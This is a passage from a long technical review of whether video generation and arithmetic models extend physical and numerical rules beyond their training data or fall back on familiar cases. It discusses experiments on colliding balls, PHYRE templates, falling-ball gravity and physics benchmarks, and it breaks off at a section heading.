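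A further experiment could test whether accurate prediction requires training on each incoming speed or only on nearby ones. It would remove every training collision in which either ball comes in at a speed within some band, say from 2 to 3. Collisions in the middle of the band would still be inside the hull and within half a unit of the training data, but the training data would include no ball coming in at those speeds. If the model still predicted these collisions well, nearby data on either side would be enough. If it failed, its success in the square holes would count as combinatorial generalization, which Kang and colleagues also studied in scenes with several objects.

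### The same law in speeds and in pixels

In physical coordinates, the output speed equals the input speed, so a straight line through two training examples gives the correct speed both inside the gap in the training data and beyond its range. The complexity of this rule therefore cannot explain the video models' difficulty.

In pixels, uniform motion is a constant shift per frame. A ball at speed 1.0 moves about 1.3 pixels per frame, and a ball at 4.0 moves about 5.1. The model has to detect this shift in the first three frames and then redraw the whole ball at the right distance in each of the next 29. A ball at 5.5 moves 7 pixels per frame, a shift that never occurs in the uniform-motion training videos. Nothing in the pixels indicates that 7 continues the scale from 1.3 to 5.1.

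Averaging also works differently in pixels. The average of the speeds 1.0 and 4.0 is 2.5, but the pixel-by-pixel average of two videos at those speeds shows two faint balls moving apart. Since every training video of uniform motion has one solid ball, a model that draws on both examples has to produce a single ball. This may partly explain why the balls in the wide gap ended up fast or slow instead of in between. Li and colleagues obtain much smaller errors outside the range with a model that represents objects by coordinates and calculates their motion step by step.

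Giving the model the physical quantities as extra input did not improve its predictions outside the training range. Kang and colleagues gave one version of DiT-B the initial state of each collision as numbers, in addition to the opening frames, and gave another version the same information as text. Inside the training range, both were about as accurate as the model that had only the frames. Outside it, the version with numbers was slightly worse and the version with text was much worse. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs led the models to overfit to patterns in the training data. As with the logarithms of the exoplanet orbits, a better description of the input did not make the network extend the rule. A speed of 5.0 was still outside the training range when written as a number, and the model still had to generate video of a ball moving at that speed.

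## Which training example a video model copies

In the experiment with the wide speed gap, the balls came to resemble either the slow or the fast training balls, which differed only in speed. When training videos differ in several ways at once, it is less obvious which is closest to a test video. Kang and colleagues studied this by mirroring some training videos and by setting colour, size, speed and shape against one another.

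### Slow balls that turn round

Two video models were trained on videos of balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. One was trained only on balls moving from left to right. The other was also trained on horizontally mirrored videos, in which the balls moved from right to left. Both models then had to continue videos of balls with speeds between 1.0 and 2.5.

The model trained without mirrored videos always kept the balls moving to the right but tended to make them too fast. The model trained with them sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames. Mirrored videos obey the law of inertia as the originals do, so adding them would not have changed the predictions this way if the model had learned the law.

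Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the reversed videos as the closest match, but those videos are not the closest in velocity. If motion to the right is positive, a ball at +1.0 is 1.5 away from a training ball at +2.5 and 3.5 away from one at −2.5. For any speed v below 2.5, the training ball moving the opposite way is farther away by 2v. The ball's speeding up is therefore consistent with nearest-case reversion in velocity, but its reversal is not. Either the model measures closeness in some other way, or it does not always copy the closest case.

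According to the paper's appendix, training videos are flipped horizontally by default. The models in the scaling experiments may therefore have seen mirrored videos too, and sometimes reversing the ball's direction may have added to their errors outside the training range. If a ball should move at 0.5, speeding it up to 1.0 gives an error of 0.5, while sending it back at −1.0 gives an error of 1.5.

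### Colour, size, speed and shape

To test whether colour or shape has more influence on a video model, Kang and colleagues trained one on red balls and blue squares with the same range of sizes and speeds. They then gave it the opening frames of a blue ball or a red square, combinations it had not seen in training. The blue ball turned into a blue square immediately after the opening frames, and the red square turned into a red ball. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests.

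The other tests had the same design. Each attribute had two separate sets of values, so any pair of attributes had four combinations. Two combinations went into training and the other two into the test.

| Attributes in conflict | What the model kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Shape |
| Size and shape | Size | Shape |
| Speed and shape | Speed | Shape |
| Colour and speed | Colour | Speed, often by a lot |
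| Colour and size | Colour | Size, in most cases slightly |
| Size and speed | Usually both | Speed, at extreme values |

From the six comparisons, Kang and colleagues derive the ranking colour, size, speed, shape.

The results are less uniform than the ranking suggests. When shape conflicted with another attribute, the models always changed the shape. But a model trained on two combinations of size and speed correctly continued most videos with the other two, and its preference for size over speed appeared mainly with small, fast balls and large, slow ones. In a version of the colour and size test with continuous values, every ball kept its colour, and its size usually stayed close to the correct one.

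Colour had a much stronger effect on speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls move much faster than in their opening frames. As a control, Kang and colleagues repeated the test with only red balls, and the predictions were accurate even at extreme speeds. The model could therefore generate slow balls, but it sped up the blue ones because every blue ball in its training data had been fast.

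### Counting pixels

Kang and colleagues propose that the model keeps the attributes whose alteration would change the most pixels. Changing a ball's colour affects nearly all its pixels, while turning it into a square mostly affects the corners. They expect size and speed to fall in between. They use pixels to illustrate the idea, but the relevant distance would strictly be measured in the compressed video, which the diffusion model learns to predict.

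A rough count shows how far pixel differences alone can explain the ranking. If one unit of length is 12.8 pixels, as before, a ball with a radius of 1 covers about 515 pixels. The table gives the number of pixels that differ between two videos when one attribute changes. For speed, the two balls are in the same place in the second frame and both stay on the screen.

| Change | Differing pixels in the three opening frames | Differing pixels in all 32 frames |
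|---|---|---|
| Red to blue | 1,540 | 16,500 |
| Radius 1.0 to 1.4 | 1,480 | 15,800 |
| Speed 1.0 to 2.5 | 200 | 25,700 |
| Ball to square of the same width | 420 | 4,500 |

Neither column matches the observed order. In the opening frames, changing a ball's speed alters the fewest pixels, because the balls have hardly moved apart, yet the model changes shape more readily than speed. Over the whole video, changing the speed alters the most pixels, because the balls soon stop overlapping, yet the model changes speed more readily than colour. Some mixture of the two counts could produce the observed order, as could a distance in the compressed representation.

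The counts also depend on the values chosen for the test. Shrinking the change in radius from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce its count in the opening frames from 1,480 to about 320, below the count for the change of shape. Red and blue are very different colours, and the training data has no shades between them. Sizes and speeds vary continuously, so a small shift can be enough to reach a familiar value. If pixel distance decides which example the model copies, shape should rank above colour once the two colours are less than about half as different from each other as the objects are from the background. A test with two similar reds could check this. Until someone runs such tests, the ranking describes these particular colours, sizes, speeds and shapes better than video models in general.

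One experiment supports the idea that the size of the change matters. Kang and colleagues replaced the square with a ring. To turn a ring into a ball of the same colour, the model has to fill the hole. If the hole's radius is 71% of the ring's outer radius, this changes as many pixels as recolouring the ring. In this test the model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. A red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The paper gives examples of both outcomes but not their frequencies.

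The video encoder, the network that compresses the videos, might also have caused the ranking. It stayed fixed while the diffusion model trained, so any emphasis on colour in its representation would carry over. Kang and colleagues replaced it with the encoder from CogVideo, an open video generator, and repeated three of the six comparisons. Speed again beat shape in all 1,400 tests, colour beat speed, and size had a slight advantage over speed. The ranking is not specific to one encoder, but both encoders had learned to reconstruct ordinary videos and may represent colour and shape in similar ways. Training a diffusion model directly on pixels would better show whether the ranking comes from the encoder or the diffusion model.

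### The formula behind copying

Diffusion models have a known route to copying, the exact denoiser for a finite training set, which averages the stored examples. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* writes it as

m_σ(x) = Σ_i w_i·x_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2σ²).

Here x is the noisy video, x_1, x_2, … are the training videos and σ is the noise level. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If one training video has a squared distance of 100 from x and another 110, their weights at σ = 10 are 51% and 49%. At σ = 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%, so the denoiser nearly copies the closer video.

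The formula does not directly apply to a ball at 1.0. A model that also receives opening frames has to estimate the clean video given those frames, so the loss-minimising average includes only training videos with exactly the same opening frames. No training video shows a ball at 1.0, so any answer for that ball is compatible with the lowest loss. To predict copying, we must also assume that the network treats similar opening frames similarly.

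Suppose a video model compares opening frames pixel by pixel and picks a training video at random, with probability proportional to exp(−N/h²), where N is the number of differing pixels and h is a bandwidth. For pure red and blue on a white background, with colour values from 0 to 1, this weighting matches the formula, with h in place of σ. Nobody has measured h for these models, but a value of 10 gives plausible results. A ball at 1.0 then reverses in about 7% of cases and a ball at 2.0 in about 0.6%. The model would recolour a blue ball instead of changing its shape only about once in 75,000 tests, so 1,400 tests without an exception would be unsurprising.

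Random choice among training cases can thus produce occasional reversals even though the reversed videos are never the closest. If this account is right, reversals should be most common among the slowest balls, and they should practically vanish if the model receives six opening frames instead of three, because six frames show the direction of even a slow ball much more clearly. The account is still only an illustration of soft matching, because comparing opening frames in this way gives the wrong result for speed against shape, as the table of pixel counts shows.

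### Why trained networks do not simply copy

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* compares the exact formula with trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A generated image counts as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network trained on 1,000 photographs produced memorized images 92.2% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 never did.

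Even the first network did not match the formula at every noise level. Given noisy versions of new photographs, the exact denoiser for the same 1,000 images returned a memorized image almost every time when σ was below 0.3. The trained network's rate peaked at about 26% at medium noise and fell nearly to zero at very low noise. When the researchers replaced the first network with the 50,000-image network at medium noise only, the share of memorized images dropped from 92.2% to zero. The opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping at high or low noise made almost no difference.

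Their explanation depends on which inputs the network receives in training. At high noise, no single image dominates the weighted average, so there is little to copy. At low noise, one image dominates, but the noisy training images occupy only small regions around the originals. A new photograph falls outside these regions, where the training loss does not constrain the network's output. At medium noise, the regions are wide enough to include new photographs, and the weights are concentrated enough to move them towards single training images.

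Other recent theories concern different limits. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* focuses on network size. It predicts when memorization begins by comparing the training loss of a denoiser that has learned the underlying distribution with that of one that has stored part of the training set. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes memorization to single examples that dominate the softmax weights, and generalization to smoother weights that draw on several neighbouring examples. Flattening the weights reduced memorization while image quality stayed high. In these theories, a trained network blends or smooths over training examples where the exact formula would select a single one.

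But these studies mostly test new samples of the same kind as the training data, and a network that never memorizes on those may still revert to familiar cases on other kinds. The models of Kang and colleagues predicted new videos inside the training range almost perfectly, which they could not have done by only reproducing stored videos from a coarse set. Outside the range, their predictions shifted the balls toward speeds, shapes and sizes seen in training. The published tests do not show that the models reproduced one particular video, and "copying a training example" need not mean that. The CIFAR-10 criterion could not settle this, because the training videos of moving balls are so closely spaced that an exact copy of one would also be close to the next.

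### Arithmetic with a square missing

Kang and colleagues took the term "case-based" from research on language models. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers that do arithmetic depend on similar problems in their training data. They call a model case-based if removing those similar problems from training makes it fail on the test problems, and they do not mean a program that literally retrieves stored cases. Kang and colleagues cite this work as showing that language models reproduce training cases, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

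The main test used all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, arranged in a grid. Hu and colleagues removed the 441 pairs in which both numbers were from 40 to 60 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the rest. Every number still appeared in training, but not in these combinations. The model solved problems near the edge of the missing square but failed in the middle, leaving a hole in the grid. When they instead trained it on a random 70% of the pairs, it solved all the others. Holes also appeared in modular addition, addition in base 9, a linear function of two numbers and a word problem about chickens and rabbits.

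The size of the square mattered, as the width of the speed gap did for moving balls. GPT-2 solved every problem in a square with a side of 10. Extending the numbers to 500 and enlarging the square in proportion did not eliminate the errors inside it, although the training set was 25 times larger.

When the models wrote out each step of the addition, they failed on a different set of problems. They solved 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48. To add 47 and 48, a model has to compute 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every problem with that step was in the square left out of training. To add 42 and 43, it needs only 4 + 4, which also occurs in the units column of many training problems. The models had learned steps they could recombine, but had not learned that a carry works the same way for every pair of digits.

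### What the hole does and does not show

A hole shows that a model depends on nearby data, but not that it copies the nearest answer. The nearest training problem to 40 + 50 is 39 + 50, and copying its answer would give 89, so GPT-2's correct answers near the edge of the square need another explanation, such as a locally learned pattern. The errors do not always look like copies either. Llama-2-7B, a larger model trained from scratch on base-9 addition, correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388 but gave 500 for 400 + 400. The correct answer is 800, and copying the neighbouring answer would have given 788.

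Pretrained models also complicate the conclusion. When Hu and colleagues started from pretrained Llama-2-7B, the square no longer had an obvious hole. They suggest that the model may have depended on cases other than the ones they removed, or that its pretraining data contained similar problems. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back, which is good evidence that the model's success depended on familiar notation. But the test can hardly count against the hypothesis if a hole is taken as case-based behaviour and a missing hole may mean that the experimenters removed the wrong cases.

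Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition after removing a square 300 numbers wide from the addition table, so the problems in the middle were 150 away from the nearest training data. The model still solved 97.5% of the test problems, compared with almost 100% after training on a random selection. They interpret this gap as case-based behaviour. The gap does show some dependence on the missing data, but a model that only copied the nearest training examples would have failed on most of the square, so the result fits better with a general but imperfect procedure for addition.

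The most relevant evidence for periodic functions comes from modular addition, where sums restart from zero on reaching a fixed number. Earlier studies had found that small transformers learn this task by representing numbers as angles, much like the circle that extended the sine curve. Hu and colleagues repeated one of these studies for sums modulo 59 but left a square of problems out of the training set. The results of all five training runs had holes, even though the training set was larger than in the original study. The network's ability to use angles did not guarantee that it would find a solution that works for every sum.

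### Later results on arithmetic

Building periodic functions into a transformer seems to help. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) modify the attention mechanism by adding sines and cosines of learned combinations of the inputs. They repeated the missing-square test and report that this made the holes less severe. But in Aguilar and colleagues' test, networks with trainable frequencies often failed to learn the right period, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how the frequencies enter the network.

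*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) also changes the structure of the network, using what it calls a logical mask. In its addition test, the model trained on only 0.4% of a million possible pairs. If the pairs form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a test pair is on average about eight steps from the nearest training pair, and many test problems fall in small gaps between training pairs. The modified transformer learned to add from this data, while the other methods failed. Since the training pairs were spread over the whole grid, the result shows better use of sparse data, not success outside the training range.

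Pretrained models also show signs of using a patchwork of methods. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, adds two numbers of various lengths, and concluded that it does not use one general algorithm for all lengths.

Models can also revert to a familiar rule rather than a particular training example. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave language models worked examples of arithmetic with altered rules and counted how often their answers were correct under the ordinary rules. The models often returned to ordinary arithmetic, and less capable ones continued to do so even after many examples. A model can give the ordinary sum of numbers that never occurred together in training, so such an answer is not a copy of a nearby example. To distinguish reverting to a rule from copying an example, a test needs problems for which the familiar rule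 and the nearest training example give different wrong answers.

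## New combinations of familiar objects and events

In the arithmetic tests, every number appeared in training and only certain pairs were missing. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test on video models, using falling objects instead of numbers. The test measured combinatorial generalization, the correct prediction of new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. The models did much better on this test than on balls with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

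### The PHYRE simulator

The videos came from a simulator that Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues introduced in *PHYRE* (2019). It models a two-dimensional world with gravity, collisions and a little friction. The balls, bars, sticks and jars are coloured to show whether they are fixed or can move. The same starting scene always leads to the same outcome.

PHYRE was originally a set of puzzles in which an agent adds one or two balls to a scene so that, once the simulation runs, one given object touches another for at least three seconds. Puzzles from the same template share a goal but differ in details such as starting positions. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports a neural network's scores on a scale that rewards solving puzzles in few attempts. With one ball to place, the network scored 77% on new puzzles from familiar templates and 37% on new templates. With two balls,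 the scores were 67% and 23%. These scores are only indirect evidence about prediction, because an agent also has to choose an action.

### Six, thirty and sixty templates

Kang and colleagues used PHYRE to generate videos, leaving out its puzzles. Each scene contains a red ball and four objects from a set of eight: two grey balls, a group of fixed black balls, a fixed black bar, a loose bar, a group of standing bars, a jar and a standing stick. Each of the 70 possible choices of four objects is a template. Kang and colleagues kept ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per template. Sizes and starting positions were random. Since everything starts at rest, the models received only the first frame.

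The six templates together contained every pair of the eight objects at least once, and no smaller set could do this. Each object has seven possible partners but only three in any one template, so it must appear in at least three templates. Eight objects appearing three times each take up 24 places, which requires six templates of four objects.

Ten people then watched the generated videos and judged, on first impression, whether the motion obeyed the laws of physics.

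| Model | Training templates | Training videos | Abnormal on familiar templates | Abnormal on new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| DiT-XL | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| DiT-XL | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| DiT-B | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Model size made little difference on familiar templates but a large one on new templates, whereas larger models had not reliably helped with speeds outside the training range. The test on new templates used only 100 videos, ten from each template. The drop from 67% to 18% is much too large to be chance, but the drop from 18% to 10% is less certain, because its standard error is about five percentage points if the videos are independent.

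### Plausible videos of the wrong event

Kang and colleagues could not measure velocity errors in these scenes, because the irregular shapes and similar colours made each object too hard to locate. Human judgement is a less strict test than velocity error, since a video can look physically plausible and still show the wrong outcome.

The pixel measurements suggest that this happened often. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures, on a logarithmic scale, how closely a generated video matches the true one. On new templates, it rose from 25.5 decibels with 6 training templates to 27.3 with 60. That corresponds to a fall of about a third in the squared pixel error, while the share of abnormal videos fell by 85%. Even with 60 training templates, the squared error was roughly three times as large on new templates as on familiar ones.

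Some of this error is hard to avoid. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) gives examples of PHYRE puzzles in which a small change to the added ball determines whether the attempt succeeds. Kang and colleagues found similar cases in their videos, where a difference of about a pixel decided whether a ball fitted through a gap. If a model's estimate of the gap is off, it can generate a plausible video of the wrong event.

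### Variety or volume?

Each added template brought another 100,000 videos, so variety and volume increased together. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. Their results on familiar templates partly support this. The abnormal rate there was only 3% even with six templates, so 100,000 videos were apparently enough to learn a template. In their speed-gap experiment, covering more speeds also helped, with no increase in the number of videos.

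A direct test would be to train a model on 60 templates with 10,000 videos each, for the same total of 600,000 videos as the six-template set. If the abnormal rate on new templates stayed near 10%, variety would explain the improvement, and if it rose to near 67%, volume would. The opposite test would be to train on six templates with a million videos each. Training time is already equal, since all the models trained for a million steps.

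The number of familiar trios may matter as well. Six templates can contain all 28 pairs of objects but at most 24 of the 56 possible trios, so on average at most three in eight of the trios in an unused template would have appeared in training. With 30 templates chosen at random, about nine in ten would have appeared, and with 60, practically all. The abnormal rate falls as this share rises, as one would expect if the models partly learn three-object events, such as a ball caught between a jar and a bar, as wholes. A model that had learned how each pair interacts and could combine these interactions should have done better with six templates. The graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation had this pairwise structure built in.

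The test may also have been slightly easier than it looks. The list contains eight objects only if the two grey balls are counted separately. If they are interchangeable, 40 of the 70 templates form 20 pairs in which both templates contain the same kinds of objects, and some of the ten test templates may have been paired with a template used in training.

### Combining attributes, places and times

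Kang and colleagues also tested simpler scenes and describe three kinds of recombination that can work. The first combines attributes, as in the earlier test with new pairings of size and speed.

The second combines events in different places. In half of the training scenarios, a blue square moved at constant speed while a red ball stayed still. In the other half, the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects were moving in a test video, the model continued both motions correctly.

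The third combines events in time. Some training videos showed two balls colliding, with neither bouncing off a wall, and others showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. In the test, two balls collided near the wall. The model generated the collision and then showed the blue ball bouncing off the wall at an unchanged speed.

When no training video showed the red ball bouncing, however, the ball sometimes disappeared after a collision. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model drew on similar training videos without a red ball, which would be a form of nearest-case reversion. They give examples of these successes and failures but no success rates for the combinations in space and time.

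### Why recombination is easier than extension

In the test with the square and the ball, suppose the square moves at speed 2 and the ball at speed 3, as in training. If the copying machine from the beginning compares whole scenes, the test scene is 3 away from the training scene where only the square moves and 2 away from the one where only the ball moves. The machine copies the second scene and wrongly predicts that the square stops. Two copying machines, one for each object, would both find an exact match and predict correctly. The video model's success therefore rules out copying the nearest whole scene in this case, but the model could still have succeeded by copying each object's motion separately.

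This works because objects that do not touch move independently. If z₁ and z₂ are the states of the square and the ball, the law splits into two parts:

F(z₁, z₂) = (F₁(z₁), F₂(z₂)).

The training videos show both F₁ and F₂ at the values needed for the test, though never with both objects moving at once. For a ball faster than any in training, a model needs F₂ at a new value, which it can't get by recombining the training videos. A model can therefore succeed on new combinations but fail on new speeds, and the same kind of video model did both.

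The split no longer holds when objects touch. The model must then account for how they affect each other, so the set of six templates had to include every pair.

### Cubes, cloth, fluids and robot arms

In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a video model on a wider range of materials. The model generates a video from its first frame and a series of actions, such as the movements of a pusher or a robot's joints. They trained a separate model from scratch for each of eight simulated environments, with 14,706 training runs in total, so they knew what each model had and had not seen of the task. Only the network that compresses the videos was already trained.

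The table gives the squared pixel error in thousandths, weighted towards the parts of the picture that move.

| Environment | What changed in the shifted test | Familiar test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Positions near the table's edge, number of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 |
| Stacking cubes | Direction of the target | 10.93 | 13.40 |
| Pushing a rope | Longer rope | 2.61 | 12.86 |
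| Moving a cloth | Size and starting position of the cloth | 63.68 | 93.67 |
| Pushing sand | Amount of sand | 6.22 | 15.54 |
| Pouring water | More or less water | 11.81 | 14.21 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | Larger workspace | 13.45 | 53.80 |
| Two-link arm | Goals in excluded corners | 5.63 | 8.89 |

Most of these shifts extend a range instead of recombining familiar elements. The rope, for example, was 2.0 to 2.8 metres long in training and 3.1 metres in the test. The sand test is described inconsistently, as increasing the amount of sand in one passage and as changing only the starting layout in another.

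Xue and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the task matters more than the type of material, because the simple two-link arm did well and the seven-joint arm did badly. But the seven-joint arm also faced a larger shift, since its range of actions grew by about a third and the two-link arm's grew by only about a sixth. The comparison would be fairer if both ranges grew by the same proportion.

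Some of the shifted tests may have been easier than the familiar ones. The error for pushing cubes was lower on the shifted test than on the familiar one. In a version of the cloth task with separate controls for the two grippers, the unweighted error fell from 12.9 on the familiar test to 6.9 on the shifted one. Xue and colleagues credit the more detailed controls with helping the model generalize. Those controls could explain why the error on the shifted test was lower than it was with shared controls, but they hardly explain why it was lower than on the familiar test. The shifted scenes probably contained less motion, or motion that was easier to draw.

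Larger models helped somewhat. For the seven-joint arm, going from about 200 million to 800 million weights reduced the unweighted error by 19% on the familiar test and by 32% on the shifted one. The largest model's error was still almost four times as high on the shifted test as on the familiar one.

The training data are on record, so it makes sense to ask whether these failures were reversions. With twice the usual amount of sand, the model sometimes drew too little, which is a change towards the training data. It also sometimes made part of the water disappear. This would fit reversion in scenes with extra water, but not in scenes with unusually little, where reversion would mean adding some. Xue and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds of scene separately. The seven-joint arm moved plausibly but with a consistent offset from its true position. We would need to know whether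 the offset pointed back towards the trained workspace to identify this as edge clamping.

### Scenes that chain several laws

The benchmark *Apple-π* (2026) tests ready-made models with 400 mechanics videos. Some scenes involve one main law, as when an object falls, objects collide or a body moves at constant speed. Others involve several in sequence, as when a ramp launches an object into the air or a curved track ends in a collision. Labels in the first frame give the relevant quantities, such as masses and initial velocities.

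Each model has five tasks per scene: reproduce the labels, isolate the objects, choose the right formula, show the scene at a given moment and generate the whole motion. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average all five.

| Model | Gravity | Collisions | Newton's first law | Several laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
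| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.695 | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.618 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.567 |

The first five models generate video. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 generate still images, so they produced a few frames at set times instead of continuous motion. Eight of the eleven models in the benchmark scored lowest on scenes with several laws. The other three, HunyuanVideo-1.5, VBVR-Wan2.2 and the image model OmniGen2, scored lower on gravity.

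*Apple-π* attributes the usual pattern to the need to carry a state from one law to the next. Suppose a ball slides without friction down a ramp half a metre high, leaves it horizontally and falls another half metre. It should leave the ramp at 3.1 metres per second and land one metre away. If a model predicts a launch speed 20% too low, its predicted landing point will be 0.8 metres away, even if it models the fall correctly.

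A model also has two chances to fail in a two-stage scene. If it gets each stage right 70% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 49% of the time, even if it passes the state from the first stage to the second perfectly. One could test whether the transfer is also at fault by starting some videos at the end of the ramp and labeling the ball with its correct speed. If the model then generated the flight no better than after a ramp it had generated correctly, the transfer would not be the problem. The average scores measure the effect of the transfer only roughly, because a chained scene might also have more labels to reproduce or more objects to isolate.

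These scores cannot establish that the models revert to the nearest training case, because *Apple-π* does not document what they trained on. A ramp that launches a ball may be a new combination for some models but not others. Some of the test videos may have been in the training data, since 36 of them came from physics-education channels on YouTube.

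## Pretrained video generators asked for unfamiliar physics

Even when a model's training videos are unknown, as in *Apple-π*, researchers can request a particular physical value and measure the value in the generated video. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with three open models and found no reliable response to the requested value. In some cases, the random seed largely determined the outcome. However, in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several pretrained models fine-tuned on videos of swinging lamps extended the pendulum law beyond the range of those videos.

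### Realistic looks and correct motion

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes, so the dominoes beyond the duck stay standing. A generated video in which the whole chain falls could look just as real but would show the wrong outcome.

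A model receives the last frame before the event, or up to three seconds of video, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. Three of the four measures compare where pixels change in the real and generated videos. The simplest divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where at least one does. If each has motion in 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or one third. The second measure makes this comparison frame by frame, the third accounts for how much motion occurs at each place, and the fourth is the squared pixel error. Scores are scaled so that a second take of the same experiment gets 100%. The best model scored 29.5%. Motamed and colleagues found that scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked.

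*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant motion in 59. It corrected both and changed the scoring to give every video equal weight. Among six newer models, about four of the 15 pairs swapped places between the old and new rankings (a rank correlation of 0.46), so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

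Scores have risen since 2025. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5% for its own model on the corrected benchmark, the highest of 17 models compared using results from 16 September 2026. The best single-image model in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) scored 43.6%, or 43.0% under the old formula, so the new formula probably explains little of the rise. That model scored 60.7% for where motion occurs but 33.6% when the timing also had to be right. Researchers can measure such timing errors precisely with a falling ball.

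### Balls that fall too slowly

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six generators the first frame of a ball about to drop from a height h between 0.5 and 4 metres. From the time t until impact, they calculated the effective gravity,

g_eff = 2h/t².

The average acceleration was between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s² for every model, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Wan 5B averaged 1.81 m/s², at which a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall two metres instead of 0.64.

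Slow falls alone do not prove that a model has the wrong law, because the video might be in slow motion or the model might treat the scene as larger than it is. But slow motion would change every g_eff by the same factor, and after Thozhiyoor and colleagues corrected each model's average timing, the values for Wan 5B still ranged from 1.8 to 49.

They also dropped two identical balls together from different heights, for which the law requires

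t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂.

Comparing the fall times of two balls cancels out gravity, the scale of the scene and the frame rate. A ball dropped from four metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from one metre. Both balls should also take the same time to fall the lower ball's distance. The last column of the table gives how much longer the upper ball takes to fall that distance, on average, in frames.

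| Model | Mean g_eff | Median g_eff | Delay of the upper ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.77 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.03 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.71 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.22 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.22 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | −0.95 |

If a model gave every fall a similar duration regardless of height, the upper ball would fall faster and the delay would be negative. The results from the two smaller models fit this pattern. In the larger models the upper ball fell more slowly, so a single default duration cannot explain all the results.

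Adding the drop height, the ball's diameter and the camera's position to the prompt did not help much. The average rose slightly for Wan 5B and fell for Veo 3 and Cosmos 2B. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 100 clips of single falling balls raised Wan 5B's average from 1.81 to 6.43. It also improved the timing in videos of two balls, which the training clips never showed. The base model could evidently produce faster falls with little extra training. But all 100 clips had Earth's gravity, so the adapter may have given the model a better default without teaching it to treat gravity as a variable. Testing this would require prompts that ask for different values of gravity.

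### Requesting a value and measuring the result

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open video generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, without changing their weights. They requested videos with familiar and unfamiliar values of six parameters: gravity, the bounciness of a ball, friction on a slope, the stiffness of a spring, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum. For gravity, they chose 5, 7, 9.8, 12 and 15 m/s² as familiar values and values from 1.6 to 25 m/s² as unfamiliar ones.

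In most tests, the generator received a drawing of a dark disk on a plain background and a prompt that described the parameter, for example as gravity like Jupiter's. A program then located the disk in every generated frame and fitted the law of motion. For a falling disk this is

y(t) = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt²,

where y₀ is the starting height and v₀ the starting vertical speed. The curvature of the fitted parabola gives g. A clip counted only if the fit explained at least 80% of the variation in the disk's position, so clips in which the disk dissolved or jumped about did not produce a meaningless value.

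As a control, Khanbayov and Kurban ran videos from their own simulator through the same tracking and fitting. Over 203 measurements covering all six parameters, the slope of measured against true values was 1.0001, with an average relative error of about 0.3%. So if the measured value stays flat in generated videos, the tracking and fitting are not the cause.

They then tested the formulas for constant reversion and edge clamping at unfamiliar values. For the measured gravity ĝ, these are

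ĝ = αg + (1 − α)g₀ and ĝ = min(g, g_edge).

where g₀ is the default and g_edge is the edge of the familiar range. Kang and colleagues' evidence of case copying had suggested the second formula. Khanbayov and Kurban accepted a formula only if its R² was above 0.1 on requested values left out of the fitting.

### Two seeds, two gravities

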